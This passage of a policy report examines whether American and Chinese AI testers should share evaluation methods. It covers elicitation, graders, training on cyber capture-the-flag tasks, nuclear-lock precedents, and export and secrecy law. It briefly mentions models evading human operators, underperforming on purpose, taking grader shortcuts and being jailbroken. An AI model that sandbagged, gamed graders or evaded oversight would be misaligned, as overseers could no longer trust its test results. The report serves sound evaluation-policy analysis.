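There is also evidence that China lacks some testing methods. Sheehan notes that technical research on frontier safety is newer in China than in the United States. He considers ways to test for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or deliberately evading a human operator, among the most valuable things the countries could share. Shanghai AI Laboratory's report supports this for biological and chemical risks, where its researchers said they needed more detailed threat modelling before they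 could settle the ratings. In other areas, the laboratory's work shows that good methods already exist in China, and a Chinese developer that lacks them might learn them more easily from the laboratory than from American developers.

A lack of testing methods is therefore probably part of the problem, but a smaller part than American proposals tend to suggest. It matters most for biology, where tests are hard to design, and for companies whose managers already want to test. Sheehan warns against treating safety as a concession China makes in return for access to American chips, because people who do not care about the problem will not do the work properly.

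### What testers could learn from each other

General information could improve tests of open-weight models, for example. An ordinary capability evaluation shows only the minimum that a malicious user could do with such a model, because anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain it. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to train a copy of their model before release to be as dangerous as possible in biology or cyberattack, measure its abilities, and compare it with other open and closed models. They cite a 2025 study in which OpenAI did this before releasing open weights.

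The central idea is to test the model that an attacker could make as well as the one the developer plans to release. A developer in Beijing can act on this without knowing which training examples OpenAI used. Tse and colleagues draw on many other published Western studies, including one that found that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger. They also recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever the developer changes the training data, the training method, the tools a model can use or the way it reaches users. Their work is good evidence that general information can improve Chinese guidance, but weaker evidence for holding official talks, since they got the information from published papers.

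The two Carnegie Endowment proposals of 2026 argue that the two countries should talk anyway. In the May proposal, Singer compares AI tests to the crash tests that cars undergo before sale, except that models change afterwards as developers update them and users discover new abilities. Neither country has a mature method for handling these changes, so Singer expects both to learn from discussing good practice.

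One of the two aims of Sheehan's July proposal is to make the models in both countries safer. Because knowledge of testing can also help developers build stronger models, he suggests deciding what to share by weighing the gain in safety against the gain in ability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. The numbers are hypothetical, and there is no agreed scale for measuring safety or capability, but the principle is reasonable.

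The other aim is for each government to know more about what the other does. Sheehan argues that without information, leaders will assume their rival has given up on safety to win the race, and may then cut corners themselves. Knowing more would help even if neither side's tests improved. For example, an American official who learned that a Chinese laboratory tests carefully for self-replication would have a more accurate picture of the race.

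Americans could learn from China too. Its regulators have extended their compulsory system of registration and testing from online content to companion chatbots, AI agents and labels for AI-generated material. Experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. Sheehan says the system did not dramatically slow innovation. He does not want the United States to copy it, parts of which conflict with free speech and limits on state power over companies. The useful lessons are administrative, such as how to process many models and revise standards when the technology changes, which CAISI has little experience doing.

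Some of the lessons are technical. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested persuasion and collusion, neither of which is a priority in CAISI's remit. Chinese developers also have more recent experience of releasing very capable open-weight models. One lesson from the breach at Hugging Face is that a good safeguard test should count it as a failure when protections stop defenders from investigating an attack, as well as when harmful requests get through. Sheehan expects that future advances in testing may just as well come from China.

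Xiao lists similar subjects for the two governments: evaluation methods, expectations about testing before release, incident reporting, risk classification and responsible release. A joint technical working group would meet regularly to discuss them as models change. Xiao also wants safe places, online or in third countries, where experts can compare methods and disagree openly.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

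The United States has faced a similar choice before. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when countries help rivals make nuclear weapons safer and more secure. His main example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation.

American engineers developed the first locks for nuclear weapons around 1960, when officials worried that soldiers in Europe might use a weapon without the president's order. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons assigned to NATO. That December John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the idea in a public speech at a conference in Michigan, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about it. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States stood to gain if Soviet weapons had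 locks too. The Soviet Union later introduced its own controls, though it is hard to know how much the American example influenced them.

This was possible because the basic idea was simple. Soviet engineers only needed to know that a weapon could have a lock and that a higher authority could keep the code. They could design the rest themselves, so the Americans did not have to show them a warhead.

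Later locks were much more complicated. Engineers built them deep into the weapon, and some could disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Explaining how to build one could reveal how the warhead worked. Ding argues that complexity also increases the need for tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by working together and cannot easily write down. Passing it on takes long, close contact between specialists, which requires more trust and creates more opportunities for secrets to leak.

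When China sought help in the 1990s with locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, the United States refused. After the attacks of September 2001, it gave Pakistan equipment and training to guard its nuclear sites but held back the locks. Pakistani officials, in turn, feared that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. In both cases the United States had much the same interest in preventing an unauthorised explosion as in 1962, but a shared interest was not enough once the help became complicated and the specialists did not know each other well.

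Another precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, is closer to AI testing because it concerned measurement. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion's size. The Americans favoured burying a cable close to the bomb and measuring how fast the shock wave crushed it. The Soviets preferred to measure seismic waves. In August 1988 Soviet scientists took measurements at an American test in Nevada, and in September American scientists did the same at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990. The scientists also got to know one another, and after the Soviet collapse some of the same laboratories worked together on the security of Russian nuclear material. But unlike a discussion of general AI testing methods, the experiment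 served a treaty that both governments had already signed and gave each side access to the other's test site.

The nuclear cases suggest that a country can have good reason to make a rival's technology safer, and that it can share a simple idea with that rival while giving up little. But much of the simple information about AI testing is already public, as the basic idea of nuclear locks was after McNaughton's speech. The knowledge left to share is mostly practical experience, such as how to tell that a grader is wrong or that a model is underperforming on purpose. This is harder to share than a simple idea, and so is closer to the later locks in Ding's account than to the first ones.

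The analogy also has an important limit. A lock does not make a bomb more powerful, and at most helps indirectly by making commanders more willing to spread weapons among their forces. A method that draws out a model's best performance, however, can help the developer build a better model. The Americans also had a device that worked, whereas AI testers still disagree about which tests to trust.

### Whether a better test changes a release

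A test gives a developer information that the developer can ignore, whereas a lock, once fitted, works even if nobody thinks about it again.

Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is the best Chinese evidence that developers will act on what they know. On August 14, 2026, the company announced that it would delay releasing the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled settings. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, wider access came next, and the company published the full weights only after completing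 its safety evaluations. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

The case supports the fifth premise only in part. Z.ai used tests that were already public and had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find software flaws, so high scores are very unlikely to have surprised it. The delay gave defenders some time to prepare, and the company says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws in open-source software. But Z.ai still released the weights, and it acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them afterwards.

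Kimi K3 is evidence against the premise. Moonshot released the weights even after UK AISI and CAISI had published their critical assessment, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But the company had only a few days to respond before its planned release date, and the assessment came from two foreign governments, one of them China's main rival. A manager could also have decided to go ahead because the model trailed the leading American ones. A result from Moonshot's own staff, months earlier, might have influenced the decision more.

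The timing of a test affects what a developer can do about the results. Just before release, the developer can delay, restrict access or add filters, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the filters. Before training, the developer can remove hazardous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, because a later user cannot reactivate knowledge the model never learned, although the user can still supply the missing information. A method that gives developers early warning could therefore do more good than a more accurate test in the final week before release.

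Much also depends on whether the developer has decided in advance how to respond to a result. Under the rules that Tse and colleagues propose, a developer releases a green model in full, stages or restricts the release of a yellow one, and suspends the release of a red one. The rules are voluntary, and a rating can easily have no effect. When Shanghai AI Laboratory rated most of its 18 models yellow for persuasion in 2025, 13 of the 18 were already available for anyone to download.

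American developers have held models back because of dangerous abilities, as Anthropic did with the first Mythos. But a company that sells access to a closed model can restrict it and still earn money from approved customers, while a company that relies on open release to win users gives up more when it withholds the weights. Confirming the fifth premise would require a case in which such a developer adopted a method from abroad, found a danger that its own tests had missed, and changed its plans as a result, and neither GLM-5.3 nor Kimi K3 is one.

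## How knowledge of testing can speed up the building of capabilities

Testers and developers want much of the same knowledge. Product teams can use what testers learn about getting the best work from a model, and engineers can use a reliable test score to see which of their changes worked. An American testing method that makes Chinese models safer could therefore also make them more capable, and a Chinese method could do the same for American models.

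Knowledge of testing can speed up capabilities work in four ways. Elicitation methods, which reveal what a model can do, also raise its performance. Developers can use a precise test to see whether a change helped. A task set with an automatic grader can serve as training material. Test results show developers what other models can do and where their own fall short.

### Drawing out an ability can also produce it

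The classic example is an experiment by Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They gave arithmetic problems to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family, and first had it answer directly. Then they added one sentence to each problem, "Let's think step by step", and let the model write out its reasoning before they used a second prompt to get the final answer.

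On MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, the model's score rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it rose from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. The sentence helped much less on tasks that required little reasoning. On SingleEq, a set of simpler problems, the score rose from 74.6 to 78.0 percent, and on a test of common sense it fell from 68.8 to 64.6 percent.

The model's weights did not change. A tester who asked only for direct answers would have reported that the model could hardly do multi-step arithmetic, while any customer who learned the five-word sentence could immediately get much better answers from it. The sentence also raised the score of a competitor's model, Google's PaLM, from 25.5 to 66.1 percent on MultiArith. An earlier GPT-3 model had reached 33 percent on GSM8K after extra training, less than text-davinci-002 reached with the added sentence.

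Developers later trained models to reason like this without the sentence. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The developer starts with a question and a program that can check the answer. The model writes several solutions, and the program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded solutions more likely, and the process repeats with another question. Since solutions with careful reasoning are right more often on hard problems, the model learns to reason carefully. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) credits checkable rewards with strong results in reasoning and coding, and its examples include work by DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi team. Bucknall and colleagues add that some reasoning models now have the old instruction in their system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

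Current elicitation still overlaps with product development, even though the 2022 scores are out of date and the sentence would add little to a model that already reasons unprompted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety framework that describes elicitation as applying "capability enhancing techniques". The developer's list includes further training on the ability under test, better prompts, several copies of a model working together, and whatever tools raise performance most. Engineers trying to build a better commercial coding assistant would try the same techniques.

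Testers can't leave elicitation out, because weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement of research priorities, finds that most evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risks. It calls better evaluation of dangerous capabilities a shared global interest that may become critical within months. The previous year's edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), also identified mutual interest in some of this research, but warned that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". The methods that would most help correct the underestimates are therefore among the hardest to share.

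### A good measure guides development

Developers improve a model through many small changes to its data, training settings and tools. Some help a little, some do nothing, and some do harm, so developers need tests precise enough to show which ones to keep.

A test's precision depends heavily on the number of tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula for the standard error of a score, the typical size of the error due to chance, when a model either passes or fails each task. If the model passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that passes 40 percent of its tasks, this is about 6.9 percentage points with 50 tasks and 1.5 points with 1,000.

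Suppose a change raises the model's true success rate from 40 to 45 percent, and the developer tests the old and new versions on separate random sets of tasks. Chance affects both scores, so the developer calculates the standard error of the difference by squaring each score's standard error, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum.

| | 50 tasks per version | 1,000 tasks per version |
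|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the old version's score | 6.9 points | 1.5 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 95 percent interval around a measured gain of 5 points | −14 to +24 points | +0.7 to +9.3 points |
| Chance that the better version scores no higher | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 80 |

With 50 tasks, random variation hides the gain, and the developer could easily discard a useful change. With 1,000 tasks, the gain is usually visible, although it would pass the usual test of statistical significance only about 62 percent of the time.

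A developer with few tasks can do somewhat better by running both versions on the same tasks, as Miller recommends. A task that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, so part of the chance error cancels out. With 50 tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the standard error of the difference falls from 9.9 to 7.0 points, which is still larger than the gain. Miller also recommends having the model answer each question several times. In Miller's example, a second answer to every question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Related questions make the standard error larger. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, it was about three times what the simple formula gave.

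This general information about test design, which proponents of an exchange would want to discuss, helps an engineer choose between two training runs as much as it helps a safety tester. But it is public, and Miller notes that Inspect, the British testing software, already calculates the standard error correctly. A developer with 50 tasks would still need the other 950, which could take a great deal of work in a subject like biology, where specialists have to write and check each one. A rival would therefore gain far more from the task set than from advice on how to analyse the scores.

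A test can also draw effort towards the ability it measures, because developers work to raise their scores on hard tests. Bucknall and colleagues call this benchmark-chasing. It is welcome if the test measures how well a model resists misuse, but less so if it measures skill at cyberattack, because a team that wanted a model with that skill could use the test to track its progress.

### A test can become training material

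In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying things and receiving rewards. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) defines an environment as a task, a place to act and a reward. A cyber evaluation has the same parts, with practice machines as the place to act and the grader's score as the reward. The paper's list of public environments includes τ-bench and Terminal-Bench, which are also well-known tests of AI agents. A developer can turn a test into training by feeding the grader's scores to a training algorithm.

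Researchers have used cyber tests to train AI agents. In a capture-the-flag contest, players break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. A computer can grade the result by checking that text. Shanghai AI Laboratory used the same idea in its 2025 tests of cyber offence. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) describes a program that generates code-breaking challenges from 50 families of algorithms. After an AI agent trained on such challenges, its success rate within eight tries rose from 35 to 88 percent on challenges it had not seen.

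*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) put hundreds of contest challenges into isolated software containers, had several "teacher" models attempt them, and used the records of those attempts to train other models. Written explanations of how to solve the challenges proved crucial, particularly when weaker models produced the training data. This suggests that a worked solution can be more useful to a developer than the problem by itself, which matters when deciding what to withhold.

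Training on a varied collection of environments can also improve general reasoning. *RLVE* (2025) describes 400 environments that generate problems and check the answers automatically. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on all of them raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original training raised it by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computing power. The model is far smaller than a frontier model, so the results are weak evidence of how much a leading developer would gain.

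A model learns most from tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. If a model has a one in ten chance of solving a task and makes eight attempts, it will succeed at least once about 57 percent of the time, and the training algorithm can learn from the difference between success and failure. If the chance is one in a thousand, all eight attempts will fail more than 99 percent of the time. Every attempt then gets the same reward, so the training algorithm has nothing to learn from. Partial credit helps because developers could use milestones like ExploitBench's to reward a model in training for getting closer to a solution.

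Reliable graders matter to both groups too. According to *Signed RL Environments*, frontier agents take shortcuts when they can, and training that rewards shortcuts teaches models to take them. The paper proposes testing each task before use, requiring that two honest solutions score 1 and a set of scripted cheats score 0. American and Chinese testers might usefully compare their practical experience of spotting faulty graders, and a developer could use that knowledge to build better training environments. Those environments would also be less likely to teach cheating, so the same advice improves both capability and safety.

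The effect also depends on how much material is shared. A developer can't do much training on one practice network, because the model would soon learn the particular route through it. One sample task in a joint paper is therefore much less useful for training than a collection of hundreds, or a program that can generate as many as anyone wants.

### Results show what is possible and what to fix

A rival can learn from a published score that something is possible before spending months on it. Moonshot's engineers could learn from the joint assessment of Kimi K3 that the best American models got much further through the simulated corporate network, but not how they did it.

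Test results can also show engineers which weaknesses to fix. The same assessment showed where Kimi K3 got stuck on ExploitBench, so two foreign governments gave Moonshot information it could use to improve the model. Moonshot may already have known all of this, since its own staff can run the public benchmark, but a smaller developer might not have.

Full records of a test reveal more than scores do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that detailed transcripts could disclose information about specific pathogens, weaknesses in a model's safeguards, or scaffolding methods. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work, so a rival could copy it without access to the model. The paper suggests removing sensitive passages that outside evaluators don't need, and giving the riskiest reports only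 to evaluators with strong security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers already report chemical and biological results in varying detail, or withhold them entirely because of their sensitivity.

It is less clear whether knowing a rival's results makes an AI race more intense. Guest and Williams compare two mathematical models of such races. In the older one, more information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. In the newer one, that happens only when a small lead in performance brings a much better chance of winning. Both rest on strong assumptions, including that each developer acts as a single rational player. A country might also race harder because it overestimates its rival, in which case accurate results could lead it to race less hard. Guest and Williams therefore consider the risk to national security a firmer reason for caution than the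 effect on the race.

### Who gains from a shared method

A general advance is a gain in capability that everyone can use, and a relative advance narrows or widens the gap between rivals. The same information can produce either, depending on who already has it.

For example, suppose an American model solves 60 percent of a set of tasks and a Chinese model solves 40 percent. If researchers from both countries develop an elicitation method that adds 10 points to each, the scores become 70 and 50. The gap is still 20 points, but both models are more capable, and if the Chinese model is open-weight, attackers can download a more capable model. If the Americans already use the method and explain it to the Chinese, the scores become 60 and 50, and the gap halves. If both countries already use it, explaining it changes neither score.

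An American official who cares mainly about the lead over China will worry most about the second case. Someone who cares mainly about misuse or loss of control should worry about the first as well, even though neither country gains on the other. A smaller gap can also be a safety problem. Guest and Williams point out that developers in a closer race may cut corners, and that each additional developer able to build powerful systems adds to the risk that one of them will be careless. Chinese officials, in turn, worry that their testers' advice could widen the American lead.

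The harm from sharing a testing method depends on how soon Chinese developers would have found it on their own. If they would have found it in two months, telling them today saves them at most two months on that method. It would probably narrow the overall gap between the two countries' models by much less, because progress also depends on chips, data and staff. Sharing a method they would not have found for years could save them much more time, but a tester is unlikely to be able to convey such a method in a general description.

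### Four risks in four areas of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues compare four risks across different kinds of technical cooperation. Two correspond to general and relative advances in capabilities. The third is that cooperation exposes other sensitive information, such as details of a country's infrastructure. The fourth is that it gives a participant an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

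They consider four areas. Verification covers ways to check claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a training run used. Protocols are written procedures and good practice. Infrastructure is the hardware and software that safety researchers use. Evaluations include benchmarks, red-teaming, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task.

| Area | General advance | Relative advance | Exposure of other sensitive information | Opportunity for harm |
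|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols carry the least risk because they mostly record what people already know, although countries sometimes use standards to favour their own companies. Verification usually confirms an existing claim, so it need not reveal new ways to improve a model. Inspectors in a data centre could still learn about its hardware and security, and a rival that helped build the verification system could hide a way to fake compliance. Developing the system openly and rewarding people who find flaws would make this harder.

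Shared infrastructure can be misused. For example, computing power that two countries set aside for safety research could be used to train a dangerous model. But each country would find it easier to notice what the other was doing on a shared system.

Evaluations are among the harder areas for cooperation because good ones rely on elicitation, and because tests for cyberattacks or weapons contain specialist knowledge that could help someone cause harm even without a better AI model. Bucknall and colleagues therefore judge verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, but add that countries need not avoid cooperating on the harder two.

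The ratings are expert judgements and leave out the benefits of cooperation. No area is rated above moderate for any risk. The evaluations row covers very different things, from benchmark statistics to laboratory studies of biological risk. Much of the high-level information in the proposed exchange, such as definitions and rules for reporting results, resembles protocols more than evaluations.

For task sets, however, the ratings may be too low. Bucknall and colleagues discuss how evaluations could advance capabilities through elicitation, benchmark-chasing and measuring progress, but they do not consider training directly on the tasks. Their paper appeared in April 2025, before the two studies that trained agents on capture-the-flag challenges. A country that shared a large collection of cyber tasks with a working grader would now be giving its rival something close to a finished training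 environment.

### How much a general description gives away

The main reply to these worries is that the material most useful to a developer is either public or missing from a general description. Much of it is public. The code for *RLVE* is available, and a team that trained an agent on code-breaking released its challenges and training software. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives guidelines for environments that train and evaluate AI agents to defend networks. The guidelines came out of a workshop in November 2025, and one of the co-authors works at the NSA. American testers would give away nothing by repeating this advice to Chinese colleagues. But the advice concerns defence, and an intelligence agency might be much less willing to let its staff publish the equivalent for attack.

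General descriptions also leave out most of the details that the four mechanisms depend on. A developer needs the prompts, tools and training recipe to copy an elicitation method, and runnable versions of the tasks and grader to train on a test. All of these belong at level 5 or above on the eight-level scale. At the first three levels, a description might include advice to allow many attempts, use enough tasks and check the graders, which a competent developer already knows.

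Leading Chinese developers can also build their own tests or use public ones, as Z.ai did for the cyber abilities of GLM-5.3. The objection to sharing is therefore weakest for cyber tests at a large company. It is stronger in biology, where good tests need laboratories and scarce specialists, and for smaller developers that lack the resources to repeat other people's mistakes.

This reply implies that the unpublished experience that would make meetings worthwhile might also help developers. Supporters of an exchange therefore have to pick out the parts that help testers much more than they help developers.

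Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provide the best data on whether tests separate safety from capability. In *Safetywashing*, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and used a statistical method to reduce them to one capability score per model, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark tracked the capability score, with 100 percent meaning the two ranked the models identically and −100 percent meaning they ranked them in reverse order.

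About half of the safety benchmarks tracked general capability closely. One of them, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had an 81 percent correlation with capability. More capable models also had more hazardous knowledge. The correlations on those tests were −88 percent for biology, −81 percent for chemistry and −86 percent for cybersecurity, and they are negative because Ren and colleagues scored less hazardous knowledge as safer. Correlations were much weaker for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They ranged from −28 to −43 percent, so more capable models resisted jailbreaks slightly less well.

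These results can support either side. A test of dangerous knowledge is nearly a test of general ability, so a developer could use it to guide ordinary development. But a public mathematics or medicine benchmark would then serve just as well, and the test of dangerous knowledge would add little. The correlations also don't show that sharing a test speeds up anyone's development. They come from multiple-choice questions and models from 2024 or earlier, and results might differ for long tasks that test one specific skill, such as writing exploits.

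The findings suggest that methods for testing safeguards are better suited to exchange than methods for evaluating capabilities. A developer that tries to raise its score on a jailbreak test will mostly get a model that is harder to misuse. The results still need careful handling, because attackers could use a list of successful jailbreaks as instructions.

Ren and colleagues also found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would track capability. Safety research has helped developers in unexpected ways before, and Guest and Williams give two examples. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer a model's training, partly to make models safer, and it also made them much more useful. Research into how models work internally seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts. Neither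 example concerns testing, but both are reasons to be cautious about predicting which information is harmless.

Nobody appears to have measured how much high-level information about testing speeds up a rival's development. The 2022 experiment measured the effect of one exact elicitation recipe, and the training studies measured the effect of complete sets of tasks with graders. Both are much more specific than the information that most proposals would share, so sharing that information may not produce gains as large.

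Researchers could directly estimate how much knowledge of testing speeds up the building of capabilities. They could give teams the same model, budget and public material, brief half of them on general testing methods, and compare the resulting models after a few months. The effect would probably be small, so they would need many teams and far more than 50 test tasks to detect it.

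## Secrecy, law and mistrust as obstacles

Some testing methods are hard to share even though sharing them would not speed up anyone's model development. The knowledge behind a test may be classified, export rules may apply to discussing it, or the people who understand it may lack permission to talk about it. Even when an exchange is allowed, each government may doubt what the other tells it.

### Tests that use secrets and tests that produce them

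Grading a model's answers about nuclear weapons requires knowing which answers are right, and much of that knowledge is secret in the United States. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so a model that answered correctly in a test could produce new secret information. The cyber benchmark in the June 2026 order is also classified, because its thresholds could reveal sensitive information about offensive and defensive operations, according to Asia Society.

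Officials can sometimes separate a method from the secrets around it. The National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic on classifiers that pick out dangerous nuclear requests. Other developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four American companies founded, but sharing it with a rival country would be a much bigger step.

Testing a model can also create new secrets. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, had been privately discussing their progress with the Trump administration since the summer. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly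 could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further research to a small team working closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). On December 8 the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

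In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied such a request and announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. But they defended testing models for these abilities before release, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

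Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The paper described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, which is probably why the company could publish them.

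A tester cannot know in advance which kind of result a test will produce. In autumn 2026, an American who urged Chinese colleagues to test their models for code-breaking would have hinted at the secret, even without describing any method. The same advice reveals much less now that the government has publicly warned about the danger.

The two countries could prepare for such cases by agreeing before any test on who hears about a discovery and how long defenders get to respond. They could also compare tests that use weakened ciphers, such as the weakened AES that Anthropic used. Keeping a result secret also has drawbacks. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the lack of detail fed speculation that common encryption was already broken and that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. A Chinese official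 who read the article could not tell whether American agencies had gained a new way to read China's messages.

### What American export law covers

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers, restrict know-how as well as goods. They define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and DTSA's *Technology Definitions* confirms that this includes spoken information. Under these rules, an American who gives controlled technology to a Chinese visitor in Washington has exported it to China. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

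Most general advice about testing would probably need no licence, because it concerns nothing on the Commerce Department's control list. The list no longer has a category for AI model weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025, the Trump administration declined to enforce it, and a November 2026 rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the list does include technology for developing "intrusion software", which could cover the working attack programs in a cyber task set.

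With a few exceptions, the regulations do not apply to unclassified information that is already public. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines information as published when the public can get it and share it without restriction, for example from a library, a public website or a conference open to anyone interested. The Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2021) similarly exempts results that researchers intend to publish.

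A closed meeting between American and Chinese testers does not count as publication, so the safest approach is to publish a method first and discuss it afterwards. However, the exemption for published information does not cover answers that go beyond the paper, and those answers are the main reason to meet. To give such answers, participants would have to rely on the information being too general for the export control list.

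Another rule, eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, bars Americans from supporting chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or military-intelligence users in China, without a licence. "Support" includes any service that the person knows may assist such weapons or users. An American who explained cyber testing to a group that included a Chinese military-intelligence officer could therefore break the rule without handing over any listed technology. By default, the department refuses licences for military-intelligence support. American officials on authorised government business are exempt from the military-intelligence part of the ban, so an official delegation has more legal freedom than a company engineer or a professor.

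Separate State Department rules on weapons and military equipment restrict "defense services", which include training foreigners to test military items, according to CustomsMobile. An ordinary commercial model is unlikely to count as a military item, but one built for military hacking might. The rules don't cover public information or "general system descriptions", as Berkeley Lab notes, so they too distinguish general from specific information.

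The law can also change without warning. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos or Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign users, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the department's move unprecedented. The department had said in three earlier opinions that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

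The department withdrew the restrictions after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the department can still send such letters privately, as it often has to chip companies. A cautious company lawyer might therefore veto even a harmless conversation. Advance written clearance from the department would relieve most of that worry.

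### Competition law and Chinese secrecy law

American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrain trade. Two developers who compare ways to count attempts or check a grader are unlikely to break it. The risk rises if they discuss prices or launch dates. It also rises if they promise each other to hold back any model that fails a shared test, because a court could see that promise as an agreement to limit supply. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict new technology, but it allows exemptions for agreements that improve technology or set common standards.

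Competition law has not stopped American rivals from working together on testing. In 2025, OpenAI tested two Claude models and Anthropic tested several OpenAI models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Companies that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned exchange. Developers could also compare methods but make their own release decisions, since an agreement about releases would carry the most legal risk.

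Chinese testers have to consider several secrecy laws. The Data Security Law of 2021 restricts the export of "important data", a category that regulators can define broadly. The revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 covers documents and data related to national security and interests, as well as formal state secrets. A 2024 revision of the state-secrets law added protection for "work secrets", information inside government bodies that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. A researcher at a state-backed laboratory may find it hard to tell whether an unpublished test result falls under any of these laws.

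Since 2021, China has banned people from sharing details of undisclosed software flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a model found a new flaw in an American company's software during a cyber test in Shanghai, the testers could tell that company but not CAISI.

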